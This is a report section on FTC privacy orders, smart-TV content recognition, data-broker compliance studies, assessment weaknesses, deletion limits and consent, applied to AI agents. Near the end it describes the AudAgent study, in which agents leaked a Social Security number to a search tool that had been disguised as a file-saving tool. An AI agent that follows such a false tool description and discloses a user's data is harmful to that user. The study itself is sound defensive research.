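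The decision doesn't mention a penalty or SpyTrac. The FTC may have investigated TechCrunch's findings and failed to prove them, or may never have investigated them. Zuckerman neglected the less dramatic parts of the order whether or not the findings are right. If they are right, his businesses also evaded the order, the strictest in the table, within about a year by using another name.

The FTC cancelled Rytr's order, with the company's agreement, 17 days after refusing Zuckerman's request, but the refusal suggests that other orders may be harder to end. A petitioner must show that the facts or the law have changed or that the public interest requires a change, and the FTC said this burden "is not a light one". It also cited an older decision that favours keeping an order in place while compliance problems remain. An AI company that wanted its order cancelled would therefore have a reason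 to comply with it first.

### Why these cases don't give a reoffending rate

The table includes only companies that the FTC accused of breaking their orders or found out of compliance, so it can't show how often orders fail. To calculate a reoffending rate, someone would have to count all the companies under privacy orders and check how many broke the rules. The FTC has many more companies under order than the five in the table, and nobody outside the agency can check them all.

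The known cases probably understate how often companies break their orders. Google, Facebook and Twitter attract scrutiny from journalists, researchers and whistleblowers, and a violation there may affect tens of millions of people. Few people would notice if a small analytics company kept a table it had promised to delete. Even Upromise's toolbar, which anyone could download, stayed available for almost three years.

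There are also reasons to discount the cases. The FTC doesn't choose companies for orders at random, so we would expect them to misbehave more than average even if orders work. An order also turns minor failures into violations. Upromise violated its order by commissioning a poor security review, which may be legal for a company with no order. The FTC also keeps receiving information about companies under order, which gives it more chances to find problems. We should compare each company's behavior with how it would have behaved without an order. Outsiders can rarely see that, but Musk's clash with his own employees gave them a glimpse.

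The orders most relevant to activity data are also too recent to judge. Avast, X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla all settled in 2024. In the four cases that ended in penalties, the median time between the order and the FTC's action was six years. At that pace, even if one of these five companies had broken its order on the first day, the FTC would not act until about 2030. Four cases give only a very rough estimate, but a lack of penalties by the end of 2026 would be almost no evidence that the five are complying.

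They may well do better than the companies in the table, because some of their orders contain clearer rules. The orders against Upromise, Google, Facebook and Twitter mostly required honest statements, proper consent or an adequate programme, which all leave room for argument. Avast's order bans it from selling browsing data from its own products for advertising, a rule that is hard to misunderstand. SpyFone is the only company in the table that was under a comparable ban, and its record is too disputed to show whether such bans work.

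The FTC did not accuse any company in these cases of simply resuming a business that an order had banned. Upromise failed to explain a new toolbar. Twitter and Facebook used phone numbers internally for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. An AI company under an order like Avast's would more likely break it in one of those ways than by selling the same feed again. It might release a new agent with poor disclosures, or start using old screenshots to choose adverts.

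## Did the orders change the behaviour of other companies?

Most AI companies have never been under a privacy order, so the FTC's record affects them only if companies change their behaviour after seeing what happens to others. A good test needs a practice that a regulator acted against at one company and that outsiders could still observe at its competitors years later. Television tracking meets both conditions and is also the nearest earlier case of a device reading its owner's screen.

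### Televisions that identify what is on screen

Many smart TVs contain automated content recognition (ACR) software. It takes frequent samples of the picture or sound, reduces each one to a short code called a fingerprint, and matches it against known programmes. According to National Law Review's *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026), ACR works whether the picture comes from cable, a streaming app or a games console. A TV maker can therefore learn which film someone watched even if the company did not supply it.

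The first major ACR case was against Vizio. According to the FTC (2017), Vizio's sets had captured what was on screen second by second since February 2014, and the company collected viewing data from 11 million televisions without their owners' knowledge or consent. Kelley Drye's *Smart TV Manufacturer “Smarting” after $2.2 Million Privacy Enforcement* adds that Vizio allegedly installed the software remotely on sets it had already sold. Vizio also helped attach details such as age, income and marital status to the viewing data, which it sold to companies that used it to target adverts on people's other devices. In its settings menu, Vizio called the feature "Smart Interactivity" and said it "enables program offers and suggestions".

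Vizio settled with the FTC and New Jersey for $2.2 million, or 20 cents per television. It had to delete the data it had collected before March 2016 and get affirmative express consent in future. The order didn't ban automatic content recognition (ACR) or the sale of viewing data. A competitor could reasonably conclude that the business was legal with a proper consent screen and that the penalty for a first offence would be small.

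Almost nine years later, on 15 December 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Sony, Samsung, LG, Hisense and TCL. He accused them of recording people's viewing without consent and selling the information for advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025). The Record's *Texas sues 5 smart TV manufacturers over data collection practices* reports that the suits rely on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. If Texas is right, five of Vizio's competitors were doing much the same thing the FTC had told Vizio to stop.

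Judges in two counties refused to order LG and TCL to stop collecting data while Texas's cases against them continued (Bloomberg Law's *LG, TCL Get Early Wins in Paxton’s Illegal TV Spying Litigation* (2025)). Texas dropped its case against LG four days later, then refiled it in a different county, according to Bloomberg Law's *LG Again Faces Paxton Data Recording Case Following Texas Refile* (2025). Texas did get a temporary restraining order against Hisense.

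Samsung settled on 26 February 2026. It agreed to stop collecting automatic content recognition (ACR) data without Texas consumers' express consent and to update its televisions with new consent screens (Zuberi, 2026, *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection*). Samsung said in a statement that its customers could already change their privacy settings at any time, and that it hoped its new wording would become an industry standard (FOX 26 Houston, *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'*).

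LG settled in May 2026, apparently on weaker terms than Samsung had publicly accepted. It must show a pop-up explaining how it may collect and use viewing data, and offer a simple way to opt out. The two settlements differ in what happens when someone ignores the notice, although the National Law Review article calls them similar. Samsung may not collect that person's data, while LG may collect it until the person opts out.

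The cases against Sony, Hisense and TCL were still pending in May, and their future is uncertain. Paxton is dropping a number of lawsuits before he leaves office (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). His successor, Nathan Johnson, intends to review all of them. Private lawsuits may not replace these cases. A federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims from a proposed class action over Sony's TVs, leaving two common-law claims (Law360, *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*).

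The Vizio order may still have had some effect on the other manufacturers. The FTC accused Vizio of not telling people about the tracking at all. By 2026, according to the National Law Review article, terms of service generally covered ACR, but many sets had it on by default with the setting several menus deep. Competitors may have added that wording because of the Vizio order, or may already have had it. But if Texas is right, they didn't adopt the order's main requirement, a clear request for consent. Samsung agreed to add such a request about ten weeks after Texas sued Samsung itself.

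The settings can be confusing even when they work. TechSpot's *Here's how to stop Hisense smart TVs from spying on you* reports that in November 2026 a software engineer, Gabriel Werneck, found a Hisense television sold in the UK sending viewing data to Nexxen, an advertising company. According to *Hisense TV sends what you watch to Nexxen*, the set sent a fingerprint of the sound about every 2.7 seconds, with an identifier that never changed. Switching off personalised adverts made no difference, and the uploads stopped only when Werneck withdrew a separate consent called "Enhanced Viewing Service". He tested one model for three days, so other sets may behave differently. Neither Texas law nor the FTC's order protects viewers in Britain. But an AI browser could easily have the same problem, with one switch for personalised adverts and another, less obvious one for sending the pages to a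 partner.

### Location data after the first orders

The market for location data also continued. Kochava did not accept an order until May 2026, although four other brokers had done so in 2024. General Motors was still selling its customers' driving data in 2024, well into the Kochava case. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two data brokers turned GM's data into risk scores for insurers, and that many drivers lost cover or paid higher premiums. GM may not have seen a case against a data broker as relevant to a carmaker, and an AI company could make the same mistake.

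The FTC's December 2024 orders against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla don't show that the two companies ignored the order against X-Mode eleven months earlier, because much of the conduct in the complaints predated it. California's 2025 register of data brokers is a better guide to the market's size, and about 16% of its 522 brokers (roughly 84) declared that they collected precise location data. Collecting it is legal if they follow the rules. There is no comparable figure from before the orders, so we can't tell whether some brokers had left the business.

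The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone carriers, can fine a company for a first offence. In April 2024 it fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million, far more than the FTC has obtained from any location broker. Both carriers had sold access to their customers' locations to intermediaries, which resold it to other companies, and had relied largely on those companies' promises to get consent. In May 2018 the New York Times revealed that a sheriff in Missouri had used one such service to track people without a court order. The FCC found that both carriers kept selling access for months afterwards without adequate safeguards.

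Both carriers argued that the FCC had violated their right to a jury trial. A carrier that refuses to pay an FCC fine can wait for the Justice Department to sue and then have a jury decide the case, but appeal courts disagreed about whether this was enough. The Supreme Court decided the dispute in June 2026, eight years after the newspaper report. The FCC's authority over customer records covers carriers but not AI companies, so the timing is probably the most useful part of the case for agents. To be deterred, an executive considering a new source of revenue in 2018 would have had to care about a legal outcome in 2026. The fines can't have ended the practice, because both carriers had stopped selling this access in 2019, before the FCC proposed them.

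### Two measurements of data brokers in California

Lawsuits cover only the companies that get caught, but California's laws let researchers study a whole industry. Data brokers must register with the state, and residents have a legal right to see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale. Two research teams used the register to check how many brokers follow the law.

van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, set out to ask all 543 brokers on the 2024 register for one person's data. A member of the team who lives in California made the requests over about seven months, using whatever method each broker preferred. The team excluded 89 entries. Fifty were duplicates, and another 29 offered no working or lawful way to make a request, for example because the website was down or emails bounced.

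Of the remaining 454 brokers, 195 (43%) never answered, and only about half answered within the legal limit of 45 days. Counting the 29 unreachable brokers as failures to answer raises the failure rate to 46%. Only 22 brokers supplied any data, and most of those that replied said they had none. Six brokers demanded the researcher's full Social Security number as proof of identity, and four of them then never replied.

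Neglect probably explains part of this. Brokers with a web form answered 72% of requests, while those that relied on email answered 42%. Some of the staff the researcher telephoned had never heard of the law. A fine against another company can only deter people who know the rule exists and expect someone to enforce it, and that doesn't seem to describe many of these brokers.

The study was limited because all the requests came from one person, and some of the emails may have ended up in spam folders. It also covered only registered brokers, which had already obeyed one law by registering, so van Kempen and colleagues think it probably underestimated non-compliance.

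Gueorguieva and colleagues tested whether brokers complied with a different duty, California's requirement to publish figures on the privacy requests they received in the previous year, such as how many people asked them to delete data or stop selling it. The researchers saved the privacy policies of all 522 registered brokers in June 2025, just before the annual deadline of 1 July, and again 45 days after it. After the deadline, only 9% met all six reporting requirements, and 45% had published no request figures.

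The 9% figure is strict because it excludes any broker that left out a category. But even the most widely reported categories, deletion and stopping sales, appeared in only 53% of policies. The researchers later compared the policies with figures that brokers had sent to the state. For 44% of the brokers they could match, the state had at least one figure missing from the broker's website. Many of these brokers apparently had the numbers but didn't publish them, although the state has sometimes filled in blanks with zeros, which may inflate the 44%.

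They also examined how people make requests, using a sample of 250 brokers weighted to represent the whole register:

- 43% gave people no way to exercise all six of their privacy rights.
- 37% demanded proof of identity for requests to stop sales or limit the use of sensitive data, which the law forbids.
- 64% had at least one feature that made requests harder. One broker made people solve eight puzzles in a row to prove they were human.

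The brokers that did report their figures said they had fulfilled more than 80% of most types of request, though these numbers are self-reported.

Neither study measured deterrence directly, because neither has figures from before the FTC's orders. The closest substitute is a comparison of reporting before and after the July 2025 deadline, which shows a small but statistically significant rise. Companies may have reported more because they feared the regulator, or just because they tend to do annual paperwork when it's due.

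The penalties are a likely explanation for the low figures. California fines brokers $200 a day for failing to register but has no fine for failing to publish request figures, and Gueorguieva and colleagues think this explains much of the non-compliance. Non-compliance with a rule that carries no penalty is poor evidence of whether fines work. It does suggest that companies won't reliably follow a disclosure rule just because it's the law, and a statute for AI agents would presumably contain many such rules.

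### California's fines and its deletion system

The state's privacy agency has become more active. It has searched for unregistered brokers, and in March 2026 it fined Ford $375,703 for making people verify their identity before they could stop the sale of their data. Because 37% of brokers did something similar in 2025, the Ford fine is a good test of general deterrence. If a repeat of the audit found that the share had fallen sharply, while unrelated problems such as broken links were as common as before, the fine would be a plausible cause of the drop.

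A much bigger test began in August 2026, when brokers had to start processing requests from California's one-stop deletion system, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). They must check for new requests every 45 days. Under the Delete Act, the $200 daily fine for late deletion applies to each request, so a broker that ignored 10,000 requests for 30 days could owe $60 million. A broker that failed to register for a whole year would owe $73,000 in daily fines.

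If penalties deter data brokers at all, they should do so here. Sign-up numbers won't show whether the law is working, because they measure demand for deletion rather than what brokers do with the requests. The law doesn't require outside audits of brokers until 2028.

### What else could have changed companies' behaviour

In several of the best-known cases, the company changed its behaviour years before the sanction arrived.

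| Company | What happened first | What changed | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T and Verizon | Press reports from May 2018 | Stopped selling this access to location in 2019 | FCC fines, 2024 |
| Avast | An FTC inquiry, removal of extensions from browser stores, and press reports | Closed Jumpshot, January 2020 | FTC order, 2024 |
| X-Mode | Apple and Google told app developers to remove its code, December 2020 | Apps dropped the code, but the business continued as Outlogic | FTC order, 2024 |
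| Samsung | Texas sued, December 2025 | Agreed to new consent screens, February 2026 | The settlement itself |

Avast faced the FTC's investigation and critical press reports when it closed Jumpshot. Mozilla and Google had also removed several Avast extensions from their stores in December 2019, after the researcher Wladimir Palant showed how much browsing data the extensions sent. Because these three pressures came so close together, nobody outside Avast can say how much each one contributed to the closure.

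Platform rules can also affect a whole market at once. Apple's option to limit advertisers' tracking used to be hard to find in the iPhone's settings, and few people used it. In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask permission in a window that appears when someone first opens them, and Gueorguieva and colleagues report that use of the option rose sharply. Without permission, an app can't read the advertising ID that location brokers rely on. Apple didn't have to prove that anyone was injured or sue each app developer. Any fall in the supply of location data after 2021 could therefore be due to Apple, even if it coincided with the FTC's cases.

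State laws make it still harder to isolate the FTC's influence. Twenty-two more states have passed consumer privacy laws since California's, so a company that improves its consent screens in 2026 may be responding to any of them. By January 2027, California will also require browser makers to support a signal that tells websites not to sell a visitor's data. An AI browser would presumably have to support it too, but the signal goes only to websites, so it wouldn't stop the browser's maker from using the user activity it sees.

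Samsung's new consent screens are the clearest change resulting from enforcement, because they were part of a settlement with Texas, which had sued the company. The agreement covers Texas consumers, so if Samsung kept its old screens in other states, the lawsuit would almost certainly be the reason for the difference. LG's changes have a similar explanation. But a regulator had sued both companies, so neither example shows that enforcement changed the behaviour of companies that had not been sued.

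Evidence that orders deter companies they don't name is much weaker. The order against Vizio apparently didn't lead its competitors to ask for clear consent, and location data brokers stayed in business after the 2024 orders. This evidence is one-sided, because a company that considered selling its users' browsing data, read about Avast and decided against it would leave no public trace. There may be many such companies, but relying on general deterrence to control AI agents would require evidence that they exist, and the public record provides very little.

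Platform owners might be able to restrain agents sooner than regulators can. ChatGPT's Chrome extension depends on Google's browser, and in October Apple announced limits on what agents can read on a Mac. Either company could forbid all agents on its platform from selling page contents and remove any that did. But a store's rules don't restrain the company that writes them, and Google and Apple both make their own AI assistants.

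## Can anyone verify compliance or get the data back?

Deterrence depends on someone noticing when a company breaks the rules. The FTC has too few staff to inspect every company under order, so it relies mainly on the companies' own compliance reports and on outside reviewers they hire. Companies sometimes have to swear to particular facts, such as having deleted data. Many must also have an outside firm assess their privacy programme, usually every two years for 20 years.

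FTC officials expected a lot from these assessments when they put Google and Facebook under order. Jim Kohm predicted that a single review might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. David Vladeck, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the companies would have to rebuild their businesses around privacy. By 2019 he was less happy with the orders, saying, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently" (MLex, *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, 2019).

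### How a company can pass a test it wrote itself

An audit normally measures a company against criteria that someone else has set, but in many FTC assessments the company chose the criteria. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains that Google and Facebook both picked a type of review called an attestation, in which the company's managers make assertions about its privacy programme and an outside firm looks for evidence that supports them. Gray thinks this can become circular, with the firm certifying that the programme is reasonable because the managers said so.

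Suppose an AI company's managers assert that they effectively control who can open users' screenshots, and as evidence supply a written policy that limits access to staff who need it. The assessor reads the policy, interviews the manager who wrote it, confirms that new employees are trained on it, and certifies the controls. The advertising team has been copying screenshots for months, but nobody asks about that team, so the assessor misses the copying without being lied to.

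Google's assessment was not much more demanding than this. Gray counts seven points in it, such as whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for evaluating risks. The public version of the 2012 report is 22 pages and covers a company with 30,000 employees. It sorts users' data into three categories, one of which the FTC blacked out. Gray saw no sign that the assessors had mapped where personal data went inside the company or who received it outside. Without such a map, an assessor can hardly tell whether data went somewhere it shouldn't have.

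The 2012 report also covered the period when Google was placing advertising cookies in Safari, contrary to its assurances. The assessor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), concluded that Google had implemented a comprehensive privacy programme, and the public version of the report doesn't mention Safari.

In *Assessing the Federal Trade Commission's Privacy Assessments*, Hoofnagle (2016) reached a similar view from reports on Google and TRENDnet. He argues that many policymakers wrongly believe assessments are as rigorous as formal audits, which lets the FTC and the companies overstate the assessments' effectiveness.

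Gray and Hoofnagle worked from public documents, and the FTC had heavily redacted the Google and Facebook reports, so the assessors may have done more testing than outsiders can see. Gray had worked at the FTC and was at DuckDuckGo, a Google competitor, when the IAPP article described her paper. But an episode at Facebook supports the criticism, and some of the details come from Facebook.

Facebook gave phone makers such as Apple and Samsung special access to its users' profiles after a certification process. In its first assessment, in 2013, PwC warned that Facebook had shown little evidence of checking what the phone makers told it. Facebook then changed the test for the next two assessments so that the phone makers only had to agree to its data use policy, and PwC reported no exceptions, according to a letter from Facebook to Senator Ron Wyden that MLex describes. By changing the test,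 Facebook removed the weakness from PwC's next report without necessarily fixing it.

### Stricter assessments and what they achieve

The FTC began to tighten its standard terms in 2019, starting with data security orders. The new orders required specific safeguards, evidence for each assessor's conclusions and yearly certifications from senior executives. A court had struck down the agency's order against LabMD in 2018 because it was too vague to enforce, which gave the agency another reason to be specific.

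The FTC's order against Avast addresses most of Gray's complaints. The assessor needs the FTC's approval, which the FTC can refuse for any reason. The assessor must use technical testing to look for weaknesses, follow up on weaknesses found in earlier assessments, and explain why its evidence is sufficient. No finding may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by management. The assessor must keep its documents for five years and hand them to the FTC within ten days of a request, even if they contain trade secrets or legally privileged material.

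Avast still chooses which assessor to propose, and presumably pays for the assessment, so an assessor that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. Gray suggested that the FTC should hire and direct the assessors itself and bill the company. She also wanted the FTC to publish more of each report, since an assessor might rely less on claims by the company's managers if its own competitors and clients could read the report.

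Even weak assessments have some value. A company that expects one has to put somebody in charge of privacy, write down its procedures and keep records. It can also get into trouble over the assessment itself, as Upromise did when its misdirected reviews became part of the government's case against it. An executive who knowingly signs a false sworn statement could be prosecuted for perjury. According to the IAPP article, Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, said that the agency's enforcement work extends "far beyond what can be gleaned from an isolated assessment".

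The newer, stricter assessments probably detect more problems than the older ones did, and the best evidence comes from Meta. Earlier assessors certified Facebook's controls three times, but the assessor under the 2020 order reported gaps that the FTC is still trying to act on.

A favourable assessment could also protect a company from enforcement. When the FTC accused the identity protection company LifeLock of breaking its order, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency shouldn't fault data security that an outside assessor had approved. Gray wanted the FTC to state clearly that an assessment isn't a safe harbour. If Ohlhausen's view prevailed, a lenient assessor would be worse than none, because its approval could stop the FTC from acting on poor security.

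### Deleting the company's own copy

Assessments cover a company's future behavior. For people whose data it has already sold, getting the data back matters more, which gets harder with every copy.

Avast had 20 days to delete the browsing data it had transferred to Jumpshot, and then had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order requires outside assessments of Avast's privacy programme, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the deletion.

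An outsider would struggle to verify deletion anyway, because a large company may keep copies in backups, test systems and analysts' own folders. An inspector can confirm that a particular table is gone, but would need a full inventory to confirm that no other copy exists. The company has to write that inventory, so the inspector is again relying on the company's word.

The order also lets Avast keep data that it needs for litigation or that a government agency requests. Avast must describe these data to the FTC and confirm their deletion within 30 days after the obligation to keep them ends. The exception is sensible because a company could otherwise use an FTC order to destroy evidence that its customers need to sue it. But some browsing records could survive for years after the official deletion as a result.

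### Deleting copies that other companies hold

Avast's duty over its buyers' copies was much weaker. It had to instruct every company that received browsing information from Jumpshot to delete that information, any models derived from it, and any software developed to analyse it. Avast then had to swear that it had sent the instructions and give the FTC the correspondence, including any replies.

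The order doesn't bind the buyers. If a buyer threw the letter away, neither the buyer nor Avast would violate the order. The FTC could use the correspondence to see which buyers hadn't replied and investigate them, but it would need to show that each buyer had broken the law. Jumpshot closed more than four years before the order became final, so some of the people who knew where a buyer kept the data had probably left.

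Complete deletion is unlikely when many buyers hold the data, even if most of them cooperate. Jumpshot had more than 100 buyers. If each of 100 buyers had a 95% chance of finding and deleting every copy, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. At 99% each, it would be about 37%.

Some buyers, such as Omnicom, could also license products derived from the data to their own customers. Avast only has to write to companies that received the data from Jumpshot, so it has no duty to contact Omnicom's customers and may not know who they are.

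Nobody can reliably get data back once it has been stolen. In January 2025, about a month after the FTC proposed its order against Gravy Analytics, hackers broke into the company's cloud storage and posted a sample containing tens of millions of location points. The order was not yet final, so the breach doesn't show that it failed. But even if Gravy Analytics later deleted all its records, the hackers would still have their copies.

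The breach is a practical reason to limit retention, whether or not indefinite storage is unfair in itself. Hackers can't steal records that a company has already deleted. An agent's provider would protect users more by deleting page text soon after a task than by promising to recover it after a leak.

### Deleting what companies built from the data

A company can also delete data and keep using what it derived from them. A broker may use browsing records to put someone in an audience of expectant parents, then delete the records and keep the audience. Deleting the records does very little for that person. If another company buys the audience and merges it with its own customer list, the merged list may no longer show where the "expectant parent" label came from.

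Model deletion is meant to remove this benefit by making the company destroy the algorithms too. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. The FTC later obtained similar terms from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition. X-Mode's order has a similar clause.

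The Avast order is narrower than the FTC's announcement suggests. The announcement says Avast must delete any products or algorithms derived from the data sent to Jumpshot, but the order refers to models, algorithms and software "developed by Jumpshot". If another part of Avast had trained a model on the same data, the company could argue that it didn't have to delete the model.

This remedy works best when a company trained a model for one purpose on one collection of data. Everalbum's face recognition models were clearly connected to its users' photos, and the company could delete the models and still store the photos. But training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers slightly with each batch of text, so the influence of one user's emails spreads across the model and no particular part of it contains them. A company could retrain the model without the emails, which may be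 extremely expensive, or try to reduce their influence with further training, which might not remove it completely.

An inspector would also struggle to establish that the model was trained on the emails in the first place. One test is to give the model the start of a private message and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, and the text isn't available anywhere else, the company almost certainly trained on it. If it doesn't, this proves little, because models learn from far more text than they can repeat. The company might also have used an old model's answers to train a newer one, so deleting the old model wouldn't remove everything learned from the emails.

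If activity data made up a thousandth of a model's training text and millions of people relied on the model, the company would argue that destroying the whole model was excessive, and a judge might well agree. The threat of model deletion is therefore weakest against the largest AI companies, unless they keep good records of their training data. The threat would be more credible if a provider trained its main model without users' activity data and put anything it learned from users into a separate component. The FTC could then order the company to delete that component without shutting down the whole product.

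### Records an inspector would need from an agent

The Avast order already requires the company to record, for every product that collects browsing information, who decided to collect it and why, how long the company will keep it, how it will delete it, and which employees can see it. These records are useful for showing an inspector what Avast meant to do. To find out what an agent's provider actually did, an inspector would need to trace individual pages and messages through the provider's systems.

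| What the inspector wants to know | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| Did the agent read only what it needed? | The pages and messages it opened, the user's request and the permissions in force |
| Who received the contents? | Every transfer to another team, supplier or customer |
| Did the provider train on them? | The sources of each training dataset, and the models that used it |
| Did they affect what the user saw? | The information behind each ranking, price or advert |
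| Did the provider delete them on time? | Deletion records for its main storage, backups and suppliers |

An inspector could test these records with planted data. For example, they could open an account under a false name, let the agent read an invented letter about a rare illness, and then search the provider's advertising and training systems for that illness. If the illness turned up there but not in the transfer log, the log would be incomplete. The test needs access to the provider's servers, which assessors and FTC investigators may get but ordinary researchers won't.

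These logs would themselves be sensitive records of the user's activity. The provider could reduce the risk by replacing web addresses with codes, storing the key separately and deleting old entries, but an inspector would then see less.

Encryption creates a similar conflict. Some providers design their servers so that their own staff can't read users' data. This protects users well against a curious employee or a buyer like Omnicom, but it also prevents the provider from showing an inspector what the agent read. On-device processing is a valuable safeguard too, but it leaves nothing on the provider's servers to examine, so the only evidence of a disloyal recommendation may be on the phone of a user who has no reason to look for it. In both cases, an inspector would have to examine the software instead of the data and confirm that people are running the same version.

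### What AudAgent can check from the user's side

Users could also monitor an agent from their own computers. In *AudAgent*, Zheng, Chen and Hu describe a tool that checks an agent's handling of personal data against a privacy policy while the agent is working.

AudAgent first turns the policy into rules that a program can check. Four language models read it separately and list each type of data, how the company collects it, what for, who may receive it and how long the company may keep it. The tool keeps an entry if at least three of the four models agree. If each model is right 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, three votes against one give about a 94% chance that the entry is correct:

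1 / (1 + (0.2 / 0.8)²) ≈ 0.94

Language models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real figure could be lower. Majority voting can also discard a correct finding that only one model makes. For example, only DeepSeek's model identified a category for temporary chats deep in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, so the voting rule would have discarded it.

Once the agent starts work, AudAgent scans the text passing between the user, the language model and outside tools for items such as email addresses and phone numbers. It notes where each one is going and checks this against the rules, treating an email address, for instance, as contact information. It can warn the user about a violation or stop the agent from sending the data.

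In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to find out more about a friend called Bob. The agent put Bob's email address into a query for an outside search tool, and AudAgent flagged it. The query broke a rule that the researchers had added on the user's behalf, not Anthropic's policy. The test shows that AudAgent can enforce a user's preferences, but it doesn't show whether AudAgent can catch a company violating its own policy.

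Another test used Social Security numbers, which none of four AI companies' policies specifically protected. All four agents refused to enter one into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files, the agents running on Claude and Gemini went ahead, DeepSeek's asked for confirmation, and only GPT-4o's refused. AudAgent used a built-in rule to block the disclosure in every case. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a check outside the model is useful because a false tool description can mislead an agent.

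AudAgent added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to a task, apart from a start-up delay of almost four seconds. Its accuracy is a bigger problem. On 100 prompts containing personal data, it found 75% of the sensitive items, and 86% of the items it flagged were correctly labelled. On a harder set of 100 samples, those figures fell to 52% and 64%. If a task involved four sensitive items and the tool had an independent 75% chance of finding each, it would find all four only about a third of the time. An assessor could still use it to find examples of violations, but a clean result wouldn't prove compliance.

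The AudAgent tool measures retention by how long an item keeps appearing in the agent's traffic, according to Zheng's 2025 preprint. It therefore wouldn't detect a provider that promised to delete a message after 30 days but kept it for ten years without sending it back to the user's computer. It also couldn't detect the provider using the message to train a model or choose an advert.

It also assumes that the software controlling the agent runs on the user's device. That might be true of some coding agents and browser extensions, but ChatGPT's cloud browser and OpenAI's dots do much of their work on remote computers, where a user can't install a monitor.

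## Can consent cover an agent that reads everything?

Outsiders can check little of what a provider does with activity data, so a lot depends on what users agreed to at the start. The FTC took up the question of consent in 2009, in a case against the retailer Sears over software that recorded nearly everything people did online.

### The Sears software

From April 2007 to January 2008, Sears showed 15% of visitors to its websites a pop-up about joining an online community. People who gave an email address received a longer invitation. Sears offered them $10 to join if they kept "research software" on their computer for at least a month, and told them the software would "confidentially track your online browsing".

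According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2009), the software also transmitted the text of secure pages, such as bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing histories. It could record the sender, recipient and subject of web-based emails. It ran all the time and showed no icon.

Sears had disclosed nearly all of this in its licence agreement. But the registration page showed the agreement in a box ten lines high, and the description of the software began at about line 75. The FTC accepted that the software worked substantially as the agreement described, but still accused Sears of deception, because the invitation had mentioned only "online browsing" and the rest of what the software collected would have mattered to people deciding whether to install it. Accurate fine print doesn't correct a misleading impression created somewhere more prominent.

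This complaint would have had no basis if Sears had described the software plainly in the invitation. The FTC did not argue that it was illegal to pay someone $10 to watch them read their bank statements.

The order therefore requires Sears to list, before anyone installs tracking software, every type of data it will record, how those data may be used and whether a third party may use them. The list must appear on a separate screen from the licence agreement, and people must then agree by clicking a button that isn't selected in advance. The FTC required no payment, but it gave Sears three days to stop collecting data through the old software and five days to destroy what it had collected.

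### Why the FTC relaxed the order

In October 2017 Sears asked the FTC to narrow the definition of tracking software in its privacy order. The definition covered almost any phone app, so Sears needed a prominent disclosure and express consent even for an app that remembered what was in someone's shopping cart. The FTC agreed to the change in February 2018. Hogan Lovells, the law firm that represented Sears, describes this as the first time the agency had modified a privacy order at a company's request.

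The FTC reasoned in its *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* that people expect an app to collect some data, and that asking for express consent to ordinary collection can confuse them, since some may conclude that the app is doing something unusual. The new definition therefore excludes software that records only its own configuration, whether it is working properly, and "consumers' use of the program or application itself".

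Three consumer groups wanted the last exception to cover only data necessary for a function the consumer had requested. The FTC refused because this limit would have required Sears to get express consent before recommending products based on someone's earlier shopping in the app. But the agency said the exception would not cover keystroke logging or tracking across other apps.

An agent that watches the whole screen would therefore still need the full disclosure. An AI browser is harder to classify, since nearly everything someone does online could count as use of the browser. The FTC's answer in 2018 was that the data must relate to a service the consumer expects. That test works for a browser that reads a page to summarise it. But if most people come to assume that their agent reads everything, the test will require less disclosure while agents learn more about them.

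### What counts as consent now

The FTC used similar terms in later orders against Upromise and Compete, another company with a browser toolbar. It required Vizio, and later location brokers, to obtain affirmative express consent. By 2018 the FTC was reserving this requirement mainly for sensitive information and for cases where a company wants to use data it has already collected in a way that its earlier promises ruled out.

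The 2026 order against Kochava is stricter about design, because agreement obtained through a manipulative interface also doesn't count as consent. Suppose an agent's setup screen has a bright button marked "Turn on everything" and a small grey link marked "Not now", and the screen reappears every morning until the user gives in. This design might satisfy the Sears order if the disclosure were complete and the button clearly labelled, but under the Kochava order the company might not have valid consent.

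Even a perfectly fair consent screen has a problem that Sears's software already had to some extent. Consent should be specific, but neither the provider nor the user can list in advance what will appear on the user's screen. Describing the agent's access as "everything you see" is accurate but tells people very little. Someone who turns on an agent in January to compare flights may be thinking of airline websites and a calendar, but the same permission lets the agent read a biopsy result that arrives by email in June.

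Asking for permission separately for each website helps, and OpenAI's software does this by default. But a single email site can contain medical, financial and family matters, and permission for the site covers all of them. Asking about each message would be more specific, but the agent would usually have to read the message to know what to ask.

### People who never agreed

To register with Sears, people had to tick a box confirming that they had "obtained the agreement of all computer users". Sears apparently had no way to check this. The confirmation also didn't cover people who emailed those users, even though the software could record the senders' addresses and subject lines. The FTC quoted the confirmation in its complaint but brought no charge over it, and its order requires consent only from the person who installs the software.

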